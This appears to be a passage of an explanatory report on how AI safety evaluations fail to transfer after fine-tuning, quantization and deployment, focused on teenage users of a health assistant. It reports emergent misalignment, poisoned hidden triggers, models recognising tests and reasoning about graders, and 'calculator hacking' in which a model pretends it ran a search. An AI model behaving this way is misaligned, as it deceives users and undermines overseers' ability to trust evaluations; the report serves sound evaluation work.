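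The larger models tested generally changed less, with some exceptions. Gemma-3-4B barely changed when Hawkins and colleagues trained and tested it in English. After training on the Portuguese version of the same examples, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as it had before. Scores on a general knowledge test did not consistently predict such changes. All the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and large models may behave differently.

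A language is also only a rough stand-in for a group of users. Hawkins and colleagues translated the same 440 requests into each language, but a Portuguese-speaking teenager would ask different questions from an adult and might ask some of them in English.

The study closest to the company's situation is *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on patients' questions and physicians' replies from an online consultation site. When a language model scored 100,000 of these exchanges against a patient-safety rubric, it rated only 27.68% relatively safe, though a health company might consider such data harmless.

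Shi and colleagues then tested the models on PatientSafetyBench, which covers five risks to patients, including harmful advice and overconfident diagnosis. After training only on unscreened exchanges, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe responses 37.98% of the time. After the same amount of training on data chosen and largely rewritten for safety, the rate was 74.68%. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 69.74% and 86.27%. Each model's score for general medical ability was almost the same either way, so the company could not have used a test of medical skill to find out which version it had. Shi and colleagues used a single seed, but Llama's 37-point gap is much larger than the nine points between Fraser and colleagues' most divergent seeds. This comparison of two ways of training doesn't measure how much safety either model lost from its starting point. The safe rate also pools all the benchmark's questions,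 so the clinic can't use it to learn how the models treat adolescents.

Fine-tuning can also change how a model talks about groups. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to judge whether a question calls for recognising a difference between groups, and to explain why. For instance, a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic as its director of religious education, but an employer may not choose a software engineer by ethnicity. Training made the judgments much more accurate, but on 435 of 1,624 test prompts (26.8%), the explanation became more harmful than the original model's. In the paper's example, the model correctly accepted the diocese's preference but added that Catholics have superior moral understanding.

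This change would hardly show in an average. The median score from a toxicity classifier rose by 7.1%, but it was tiny both before and after. Pan and colleagues found the 435 cases by comparing the two models' explanations prompt by prompt, with a second language model as the final judge. Human labels agreed with about 85% of the cases that judge flagged, so some of the 435 are probably false positives. Further training on safer explanations reduced the number to 119, but it used the same prompts that had produced the 435 cases, so it doesn't show how the model would do on new ones.

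None of these studies compares failure rates before and after fine-tuning for teenagers, or for any other group defined by who is asking. They show that fine-tuning can weaken safety more for some languages and prompts than for others. We don't know whether it weakens safety more for the clinic's patients, so the company can't assume that the average loss applies to them.

### Misbehaviour outside the training topic

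Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can also change its behavior on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to produce text expressing a wish to harm people or take power in response to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested how general emergent misalignment is. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and a language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They counted a model as showing emergent misalignment if the insecure-code copy scored significantly worse than the secure-code copy.

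The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it with both seeds tested. Three more showed it with one seed, and seven didn't show it at all. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was 0.99 points with one seed, which was not statistically significant, and 2.06 points with the other, which was highly significant. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models (a correlation of 0.67 with size), and the two models that showed it with both seeds had more than 200 billion parameters. In Hawkins and colleagues' experiments, smaller models generally changed more, so neither small nor large models are a safe choice in general.

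A model that shows no emergent misalignment may still have become less safe. Schreiber and Goldstein compare the insecure version with the secure one, deliberately excluding any damage that both kinds of training cause.

They also found that misalignment tended to appear late, after the model had learned most of its task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task learning. This is useful to a developer, but "avoided" here means that the test found no statistically significant difference, which is weaker than an upper bound on failures. They report that early stopping was less effective for medical training, where it avoided the spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases. Two checkpoints from the same run can differ greatly in safety, so a certificate has to identify which one the tester used.

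Hidden triggers are the extreme case, because the affected group is the set of prompts that contain a planted word or pattern, and an ordinary sample of user prompts will almost never include one. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows in small open models that diluting poisoned training data can strengthen its effect, so a low share of bad examples is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Compression

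After fine-tuning, developers often quantize a model, which means storing each of its weights with fewer bits so that it takes up less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that developers commonly evaluate the full-precision model and apply the result to the compressed one. If the company tested its assistant and then compressed it to run on the clinic's own computers, the clinic would be relying on a test of the uncompressed version.

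*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the experiments behind that article. The main experiment compressed Qwen3.6-27B in steps from 16 bits per weight to about one. At every step, the model refused 98% of directly harmful requests and about 33% of harmless but alarming ones, and it chose the unbiased answer to about 97% of ambiguous multiple-choice questions. Its scores also stayed flat on a test of whether it found a stereotyped continuation more likely than its opposite.

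On open-ended questions, however, an independent judge model found stereotypes in 24 to 27% of the compressed models' answers across eight languages. In such a question, a landlord might mention that some late-paying tenants are students and some are middle-aged. A company that ran only the refusal and multiple-choice tests would have missed all of these stereotypes.

It is less clear whether compression caused the stereotypes. The rates from the independent judge were nearly flat, at 23.8%, 26.7% and 26.6% as compression increased from 4-bit to 1-bit. Those from a smaller judge, in the same family as the tested model, were much lower but rose from 4.2% to 7.8%. Ferrara treats the increase as provisional, so his conclusion that compressed models reach users "measurably more biased" is too strong for this test. A second benchmark supports that conclusion better, since the independent judge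 flagged biased continuations in 13.5% of the 4-bit model's responses and 23.0% of the 2-bit model's.

Those labels are unreliable. The "4-bit" version of Qwen used an average of 5.2 bits per weight, and the "2-bit" version used 2.8, because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. The labels therefore overstate the compression, although the article mistakenly says they understate it. A certificate should identify the exact file, not just the label.

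Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, provide the best evidence on groups. They compressed ten models in five ways each and compared the answers to the same questions before and after. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, 13 to 14% of answers changed even where the average bias score did not change significantly. Among the compressed versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers became 10.3% less common for questions about short people and 7% more common for questions about men. The largest changes they report, a 14.1% improvement for one group and an 18.6% deterioration for another, come from different models.

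Milder compression did less damage. Storing weights in 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the average bias scores, compared with 9 to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Answers were much more likely to change when the model had been uncertain about them, so a developer could check those first. But Hua and colleagues sorted the questions, which were all in English, by the people they were about. A question about short people can come from anyone, so the results don't measure whether compression makes a model treat teenage users worse.

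### What to retest

The safe assumption is that a test result applies only to the configuration tested. After a change, the old result can help the company decide where to look for failures, but it does not bound the new failure rate.

| Change | What the clinic needs before relying on the assistant |
|---|---|
| New fine-tuning data | A new test on teenagers in every language they use, plus a check for misbehaviour on unrelated topics |
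| Same data, but a new seed or stopping point | The same new tests, on the checkpoint that the company will release |
| Compression | A new test on teenagers using the compressed file, with open-ended questions as well as refusal tests |
| Different temperature | A new test on teenagers at the temperature they will get, or at several if users can change it |
| Different system prompt, tools or filters | A new test on teenagers with the whole system in place |

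A filter that only replaces some responses with a refusal is a partial exception. It can't raise the failure rate for single responses as long as a refusal never counts as a failure, but refusing to answer a teenager in crisis might count as one.

The company may ask whether it could carry the old certificate over by testing only for new failures. Let q be the share of cases in which the new version fails and the old one would have passed. Then

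new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + q.

Suppose the old certificate puts the teenagers' failure rate below 1%, and 299 fresh prompts from teenagers produce no failures in the new version. Those 299 results alone support a limit of 1% for the new version. They also put q below 1%, but adding that to the old certificate's limit means the clinic could claim only a rate below 2%. The combined claim also carries two risks of error, one from each test.

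Comparing the versions prompt by prompt is still worthwhile because it can reveal changes that cancel out in an average, as Pan and colleagues and Hua and colleagues both found. If the company then trains on the prompts the model failed, it needs new prompts for the next certificate. Each retest also gives an unsafe version another chance to pass by luck, so the clinic should limit the total risk of error across all the tests.

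## How do test sets sorted by severity differ from real use?

The clinic wants to know how often the assistant will fail in use, and a test set sorted into minor, moderate and severe questions can give a very different figure. A company that has to retest after every change will still want to reuse the questions it already has, because they are easy to run again and useful for comparing versions.

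In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also reports a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, in which automated graders found that an updated GPT-5 behaved as desired 91% of the time. Because the test used difficult conversations, its 9% failure rate may not hold for the 0.05% of messages in real use. Multiplying the two figures (0.05% × 9% = 0.0045%, or 4.5 failures per 100,000 messages) therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often the chatbot fails.

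Let S stand for a message with such signs. The full failure rate is

P(failure) = P(S) × P(failure | S) + P(not S) × P(failure | not S).

The 9% used for P(failure | S) in the quick multiplication comes from test conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to draw out bad responses. OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The multiplication also omits the second half of the formula, which includes people whose distress the detector missed. The model may well respond worst to them, because subtle signs of distress are hard for it to detect too.

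Even the 0.05% is uncertain because, as OpenAI explains, a detector for rare events must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. Suppose 50 in 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a detector catches 45 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 145 messages, nearly three times the true number. The rate also depends on whether messages or users are counted. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is three times the share of messages even though the criterion is narrower.

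### The mix of severity levels

The mix of severities is the easiest difference to correct. The company can weight each stratum's failure rate by its share of real questions, as with the limits on strata. For example, the assistant might fail on 1% of minor questions, 3% of moderate ones and 10% of severe ones.

| Mix of minor, moderate and severe questions | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
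| Equal thirds, as in a balanced test set | (1% + 3% + 10%) / 3 | 4.7% |
| 97%, 2.5% and 0.5%, as a general health service might see | 0.97% + 0.075% + 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 20%, 40% and 40%, as a crisis service might see | 0.2% + 1.2% + 4% | 5.4% |

The balanced test set overstates the general service's failure rate about fourfold and slightly understates the crisis service's. Almost nine-tenths of the general service's failures come from minor questions. If the true failure rate on these were 2% instead of 1%, the overall rate would nearly double, whereas doubling the rate on severe questions would add only 0.05 percentage points. A company that spends most of its effort on severe questions may therefore know least about the questions that most affect its overall failure rate.

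To reweight for the clinic, the company needs the mix of questions that teenagers ask there, which may be very different from the mix for all users. As before, it also has to assume that the test questions in each stratum resemble the ones teenagers ask.

### Prompts chosen for being hard

Choosing hard prompts violates that assumption. Suppose nine in ten severe questions in real use are straightforward, and the assistant fails on 0.2% of them. The rest are tricky, and the assistant fails on 10% of those. Its true failure rate on severe questions is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.18%. If the company tests only the tricky severe questions, it will measure a rate of 10%, and its estimate for the crisis service will be 5.4% when the true figure is about 1.9%. Reweighting the strata can't fix this, because the error is in the failure rate measured within the severe stratum.

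An overestimate errs on the side of caution, but it can still mislead, because hard prompts are chosen for being hard for particular models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI built its test sets around cases that existing models handled badly. A new version can improve much more on those cases than elsewhere. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 allows a rough check, because OpenAI estimated the improvement both on hard tests and in real traffic.

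| Area | Failures on the hard test, before and after | Reduction on the hard test | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 3% | 94% | 80% |

In two of the three areas, the update looked better on the hard test than in real traffic. The way the test prompts were selected probably explains part of this. If testers collect prompts on which a model failed, some of those failures were bad luck, and the score will rise on a second run even if the model hasn't changed. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's traffic estimates may also reflect other safeguards introduced at about the same time. Grading hard cases is also uncertain, since expert clinicians agreed with each other on only 71 to 77% of responses.

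Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report failure rates on hard prompts and in real use for four successive GPT-5 models. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, failures on hard self-harm prompts fell by three-quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. In real use, the rate fell by only a third, from 5.6 to 3.7 per 100,000 responses. These real-use rates are close to the 4.5 from the quick multiplication, but they don't support that estimate, because the models, the unit and the definition of failure were all different.

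A hard test can also miss a change entirely. None of the four models failed on any of the hard prompts about extremism, but in use, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

### Long conversations and missing users

Many test prompts ask for a single response, but a distressed teenager may write for an hour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports self-harm tests on fixed prompts and in long conversations. On the fixed prompts, where graders check only the last response, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5.5% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the older GPT-5.5. In the long conversations, where a simulated user tries to provoke failures, Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5, failing in 14.4% of its responses compared with 13.2%. Length alone may not explain the higher rates in these conversations, because the simulated user was adversarial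 and the two tests count failures differently.

The clinic also can't work out how many conversations go wrong from a failure rate per response. If every conversation had ten responses and 14.4% of all responses failed, the share of conversations with at least one failure could be anywhere from 14.4% to 100%, depending on how the failures cluster.

Some users never appear in a test set built from real chats, because developers can use only the chats they are allowed to keep and study. A teenager asking about self-harm, for example, has more reason than most to choose a private mode. Suppose a fifth of these teenagers' conversations are missing, and the assistant fails in 1% of the rest. Its failure rate across all their conversations could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%. Reweighting doesn't help, because the developers have no failure rate for the missing conversations.

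### Signs that a test is a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and recent models are good at recognising them. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or real use. The copy classified 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from six groups of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. They also searched the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it, and found it in 0.84 to 76% of test transcripts, depending on the test, but in only 0.12% of real conversations.

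Those tests covered coding, mathematics, scheming and cheating, and their results may not carry over to health questions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that many of the company's usual tests draw on real traffic and don't have this problem. The risk for a severity set probably depends on where its questions came from. Questions that a language model wrote to order, as in Ji and colleagues' dataset, are more likely to look artificial than questions from real users.

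### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's answer to these problems, published in June 2026, is deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues start with conversations that users had with a model Y already in service. They pick user messages at random, keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest. The candidate model X then writes the next response. Automated graders check it for known kinds of misbehavior, and a separate automated audit looks for new kinds. For each category c, the forecast is

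r_c(X → Y) = the share of X's responses to Y's conversations that fall in category c.

The replays estimate r_c(X), the rate once X is in use. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on X's real conversations to check the estimate. Because they sample at random rather than favouring hard cases, the severity levels appear in roughly their natural proportions. Each replay covers only one response, so it can't show how a long conversation with X would develop. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments with several turns.

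The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of undesirable behavior, from unsafe help with self-harm to lying about tool use. Their main forecast was for GPT-5.4. They registered a first version of the forecast before the model's release, then improved the method and registered a second version after the release but before looking at the outcomes.

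The simulation's most favourable result was correctly predicting a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%) among categories of forbidden content whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold between models. OpenAI's hard prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they had produced no failures and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was still more accurate, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10, but there are very few cases.

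The simulation was less successful at forecasting the actual rates. In 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, its forecast was more accurate than assuming that the rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but it was no more accurate on average. It beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI's public summary emphasises the categories with large changes, which arguably matter most for a release, but nobody knows which categories those are until the model is in use.

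The three categories closest to the clinic's concerns all favour the simple assumption. The rates below are per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated system and the real one. They estimate that a perfectly faithful simulation would have kept every error within about 2.5-fold. Better engineering could therefore make the forecasts much more accurate, but a 21-fold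 underestimate would invalidate a certificate. Still, a retrospective test on GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, showed that the audit would have found the problem before release.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real traffic. Later models may recognize replays more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Several different models had produced those sessions, so the replay may not explain the whole difference. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

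Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools, because the outside world has changed since the original conversation. An assistant that looks up appointments or prescriptions would have this problem. For coding, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original session, the code as it was at the time and records of past tool use. When a judge model was given a real session and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

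OpenAI has continued to use the method but hasn't yet published a fair check of its next forecast. The GPT-5.6 system card reports a median error of 1.2-fold for forbidden content, but OpenAI got that figure by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, which tests the simulator rather than a forecast for a new model. OpenAI had also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 before its release, but then changed its methods too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the outcome. Checking a certificate later requires keeping the measuring procedure fixed.

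### What replayed traffic says about a group

Williams and colleagues break down their results by type of misbehavior, by model and, for some models, by week, but not by age, language, country or any other user characteristic. The clinic therefore can't tell from these results whether the forecasts are equally accurate for teenagers.

The sample also leaves out a good deal of traffic:

- users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
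- Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history
- ChatGPT Enterprise accounts and OpenAI's own employees
- products that other companies build through OpenAI's programming interface (API)
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, apart from the separate coding experiment
- conversations with file attachments

A teenager who attaches a photo of a rash is therefore missing, as is every user of a health assistant that another company runs through the API. Many clinics would use an OpenAI model through such an assistant.

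Even so, dividing a rate from representative traffic by the group's mass gives an upper limit on the group's rate, as it did for strata. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses about self-harm at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000. If teenagers received 2% of the responses, their rate would be at most 3.7/0.02 = 185 per 100,000, or about 0.19%, even if every failure involved a teenager. That is well below the clinic's limit of 1%, and calculating it doesn't require identifying any teenagers. It is still far from a certificate for the clinic, because it covers one kind of failure, relies on OpenAI's graders, ignores sampling error and applies only to the traffic in the sample.

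The limit weakens quickly as the group gets smaller. If messages with signs of suicidal thoughts make up 0.05% of traffic, the failure rate for them could be as high as 3.7/50, or 7.4%. If teenagers send 2% of those messages, that is one message in 100,000. The limit allows 3.7 failures per 100,000 messages, so it can't rule out failure on every one of the teenagers' messages. An overall rate is therefore least informative about teenagers in crisis, the group the clinic worries about most.

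An audit can also miss a new kind of failure if it occurs mainly in a small group. Williams and colleagues designed their audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations to find any new type of misbehavior that occurred in at least 3 in 100,000 responses, assuming that the audit would notice any type with ten examples. Suppose one response in 10,000 goes to a patient at a clinic for teenagers, and the model begins to fail in a new way in a fifth of those responses. The overall rate would be 2 in 100,000, so the audit might miss the failure.

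OpenAI runs separate safety tests for teenage users, but with hard cases. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes tests for users under 18 in six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for under-18s switched on, so they don't cover teenagers the system misclassifies as adults. OpenAI also warns against reading the results as estimates of how often failures occur.

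The company could run a replay for one group by sampling only conversations with the clinic's teenage patients and having each new version of the assistant respond to them. It would need permission to use those conversations, a reliable way to tell which users are teenagers, and enough of them to support a bound.

### A version for outsiders

Regulators and researchers usually have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered free access to older ChatGPT models to people who agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

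Forecasts for three GPT-5 models were off by an average factor of 2.44 when made from 100,000 WildChat conversations per model, compared with 1.75 when made from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which makes them useful for rough comparisons.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. They found 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If an outsider measures 0.2% on WildChat, the real rate could be 2%, which is above the clinic's limit. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks as in the others. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning,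 but hiding it from the graders made the forecasts only somewhat worse.

WildChat has some of the same gaps as a severity set. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll expected that people who volunteer their chats for publication might not represent more sensitive uses. These volunteers seem very unlikely to represent teenagers in crisis. Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies on WildChat prompts, but they could check real-world rates only for OpenAI's models.

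### What severity sets do well

Test sets sorted by severity are still useful because random traffic seldom contains rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it recommends targeted tests and deliberate attacks for rarer failures.

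Severe cases are also hard to find by random sampling. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a tester would have to sample about 2 million messages to collect 1,000 with signs of suicidal thoughts. A severity set provides those cases immediately. One failure on a realistic severe prompt shows that the model can fail in that way, whatever the mix of prompts, and the developer can try to fix it before anyone is hurt. A test on hard prompts that finds no failures is weaker evidence, because its failure rate applies only to prompts chosen in the same way.

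A company can keep much of this advantage and still estimate a real-world rate if it knows how likely each message was to enter the sample. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a detector flags 500 out of 1 million real messages. The company tests all 500, plus a random 1,000 of the rest, each of which represents about 1,000 messages. If the assistant fails on 10 of the flagged messages and none of the others, the estimated overall rate is 10 in 1 million. The company can't make this correction for prompts chosen because an earlier model had failed on them, since nobody knows how many similar messages each one represents.

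The true failure rate could be much higher than the estimated 10 in 1 million, however. By the rule of three, if 1,000 ordinary messages produce no failures, the upper bound on their failure rate is still about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures among the million. Testing more crisis messages would tell the company more about people in crisis, but it would barely lower the overall bound. The company would have to test more ordinary messages to do that.

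## How can evaluators tell who is in a group and what harms them?

The company couldn't tell how the assistant treats teenagers even from a perfectly random sample of conversations, because people seldom mention their age, illnesses or income when they ask a question. "Can I take two of these?" could come from a healthy adult or from a fifteen-year-old with a kidney condition, and an answer that is fine for the adult could injure the teenager. The evaluator has to establish who is asking and whether the answer would harm that person, and a mistake about either can let an unsafe assistant pass.

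### Four ways to define a group

The simplest way to find out who belongs to a group is to ask people or check existing records. The clinic could link its patients' dates of birth to their conversations. The dates are accurate, although a parent may sometimes type on a child's account. But because the conversations are intimate, linking them would create a sensitive new file. A consumer service may have only the age that users gave when they signed up, and some teenagers lie about their age. Few services have any record of which users are poor, and people can't report an illness that nobody has diagnosed.

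Some services infer the attribute instead. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The system classified roughly 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal. It also misclassifies adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version, some of whom may have to submit an official ID or a selfie video to leave it. Predictions can also change over time, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, so an account may join the group during a test.

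An assistant inside another company's app may have to judge a user's age from the conversation alone. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, point out that clues such as exams and parental rules emerge slowly and may concern the user's child or the user's own past. On synthetic Chinese dialogues, half of them with minors, their detector scored 6.37 F1 points higher than a similar model asked directly. Real users are rarely so evenly split, and where minors are scarce, most of the people flagged may be adults. False alarms can likewise outnumber real cases in detecting suicidal thoughts. Such a detector also has to profile adults to find minors, so Zhang and colleagues add a step to decide whether a conversation justifies guessing the user's age.

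Models also make errors when they estimate age from speech. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested models on recordings of children under 13, and 2.5% to 42.5% of responses placed the children above 13. One model put children aged 5 to 10 in their thirties and forties because a software library had silently encoded the recordings twice. If software determines who is in the group, a certificate should identify that software as exactly as it identifies the model.

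Evaluators can define a group by topic or language instead of asking who the user is. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) sorted messages into six kinds of mental health crisis, such as suicidal ideation and self-harm. Four experts and three language models labelled 206 messages, and the model that agreed best with the experts then labelled another 2,046. Sorting by topic works well for people who state their problem plainly. But the chatbots tested in the paper handled indirect signs of risk poorly, and if the sorting model also misses those signs, the group will leave out the people whom the chatbots serve worst. A message's language is easier to detect than its topic, but it is only a rough guide to who is writing.

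Finally, testers can invent the users. They then know who is in the group, and nobody's privacy is at stake, but the invented people may not resemble real ones. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models spoke well of African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgments when only the dialect implied it. Testers who only state the user's race in a profile could miss this bias.

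| Definition | Accuracy | Privacy | What a certificate could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared or recorded attribute | High with checked records, lower when users can enter anything | Links personal records to conversations | Users recorded as aged 13 to 17 |
| Inferred attribute | Depends on the detector and can change over time | Profiles people outside the group too | Users whom a named detector classifies as under 18 |
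| Topic or language | Good for plain statements, poor for hints | Needs the text but not the user's identity | Messages on that topic or in that language, whoever sent them |
| Simulated profile | Membership is certain, but realism is not | Needs no real users | Conversations generated by a specified simulator |

### When the group labels are wrong

Wrong labels mix the failure rates of two populations. Suppose the assistant has 100,000 conversations, 2,000 of them with teenagers, and fails in 1.5% of the teenagers' conversations and 0.2% of the adults'. An age detector misses 12% of the teenagers and wrongly flags 2% of the adults. The evaluator's "teenage" sample then contains 1,760 conversations with teenagers and 1,960 with adults, and its failure rate is

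(1,760 × 1.5% + 1,960 × 0.2%) / 3,720 = 0.8%.

The assistant appears to meet the clinic's 1% limit, although its true rate for teenagers is 1.5%. The detector mistakes only 2% of adults for teenagers, but there are so many adults that they make up more than half of the sample.

The teenagers whom the detector misses may also be treated worse than those it finds, because a service can switch on extra protections only for users it recognises as minors. If the assistant fails in 0.5% of conversations with recognised teenagers and 5% of conversations with the 12% who are missed, its failure rate for all teenagers is 0.88 × 0.5% + 0.12 × 5% = 1.04%. An audit of recognised teenagers alone would give a rate of 0.5%, less than half the rate for all teenagers.

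An evaluator can weight each conversation by the probability that it came from a teenager, instead of labelling it as teenage or adult. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) describes this method for other predictors. The resulting estimate can still be wrong. Suppose a detector gives each of 100 conversations a 30% chance of being with a teenager, and exactly 30 of them are. If the assistant fails in six of those 30 and in none of the rest, the teenagers' failure rate is 20%. The weighted estimate is only 6%, because with equal weights it is the same as the failure rate across all 100 conversations.

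Chen, Kallus and colleagues studied this problem in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) for attributes such as race, which lenders and regulators sometimes guess from surnames and addresses. They found that weighting tends to understate a disparity, while yes-or-no labels generally overstate it. But yes-or-no labels understated the gap in the teenage example, so an evaluator can't count on the error going in a safe direction.

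### The same answer for different users

Evaluators can know who is in a group without knowing what harms them. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much a safety rating depends on knowing the user. They used Reddit posts to write 24 questions about health and 24 about personal finance that anyone might ask, and had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer them. People with professional experience in the two fields invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client faced several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

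Another model, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for a client whose profile it was shown. For a generic user, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". The same answers scored 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability, but only 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for those with high vulnerability. This drop appeared in both fields and with all three models. For clients with medium vulnerability, health advice scored about a point lower than for a generic user, while financial advice scored about the same.

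Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could close this gap by explaining their situation. They added one, three or five facts about the client to each question and collected new answers. To choose the facts, they asked chatbot users which ones they would probably mention and professionals which ones mattered most for safety. For health questions, the two groups' top five had an average of 4.5 facts in common. With more facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but it stayed about a point below the rating from a judge who knew nothing about the client. What users disclose evidently helps somewhat, but it doesn't make up for everything the assistant fails to ask or consider.

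These results are a good reason to show the judge the user's circumstances, but they don't measure how often the advice would hurt anyone. Nobody compared o3's ratings with experts' ratings. Kempermann and colleagues take the consistent pattern across models and fields as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable, but a judge that marked answers down whenever it read about hardship would have been just as consistent. The researchers also used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability in each topic, tested single answers, and relied on what people said they would disclose. To turn the scores into a certificate, the clinic would have to decide which scores count as failures and count them, because an average of 5 can include some 2s.

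The simulated users in *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) more closely match the clinic's patients. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Without a system prompt, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria. With a prompt giving the user's age range and some safety instructions, they failed 24.9%. The comparison can't separate the effect of giving the age range from that of the instructions. Both rates are higher than a rate per conversation would be, because a chatbot that failed a criterion in any version of a scenario was counted as failing it.

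The prompt helped much more with some harms than others. Failures to discourage emotional dependence on the chatbot fell from 54% to 15%. But failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%, and an age label is little help if the model doesn't detect those signs.

Mock and colleagues also varied how the simulated teenager behaved. Without the prompt, chatbots failed the test on emotional dependence 17.6 percentage points more often when the teenager refused outside help than when the same teenager accepted it. The test's failure rate for teenagers therefore depends on how many simulated teenagers refuse help, which the test's designers chose. Clinicians, but no adolescents, checked whether the simulated messages sounded realistic.

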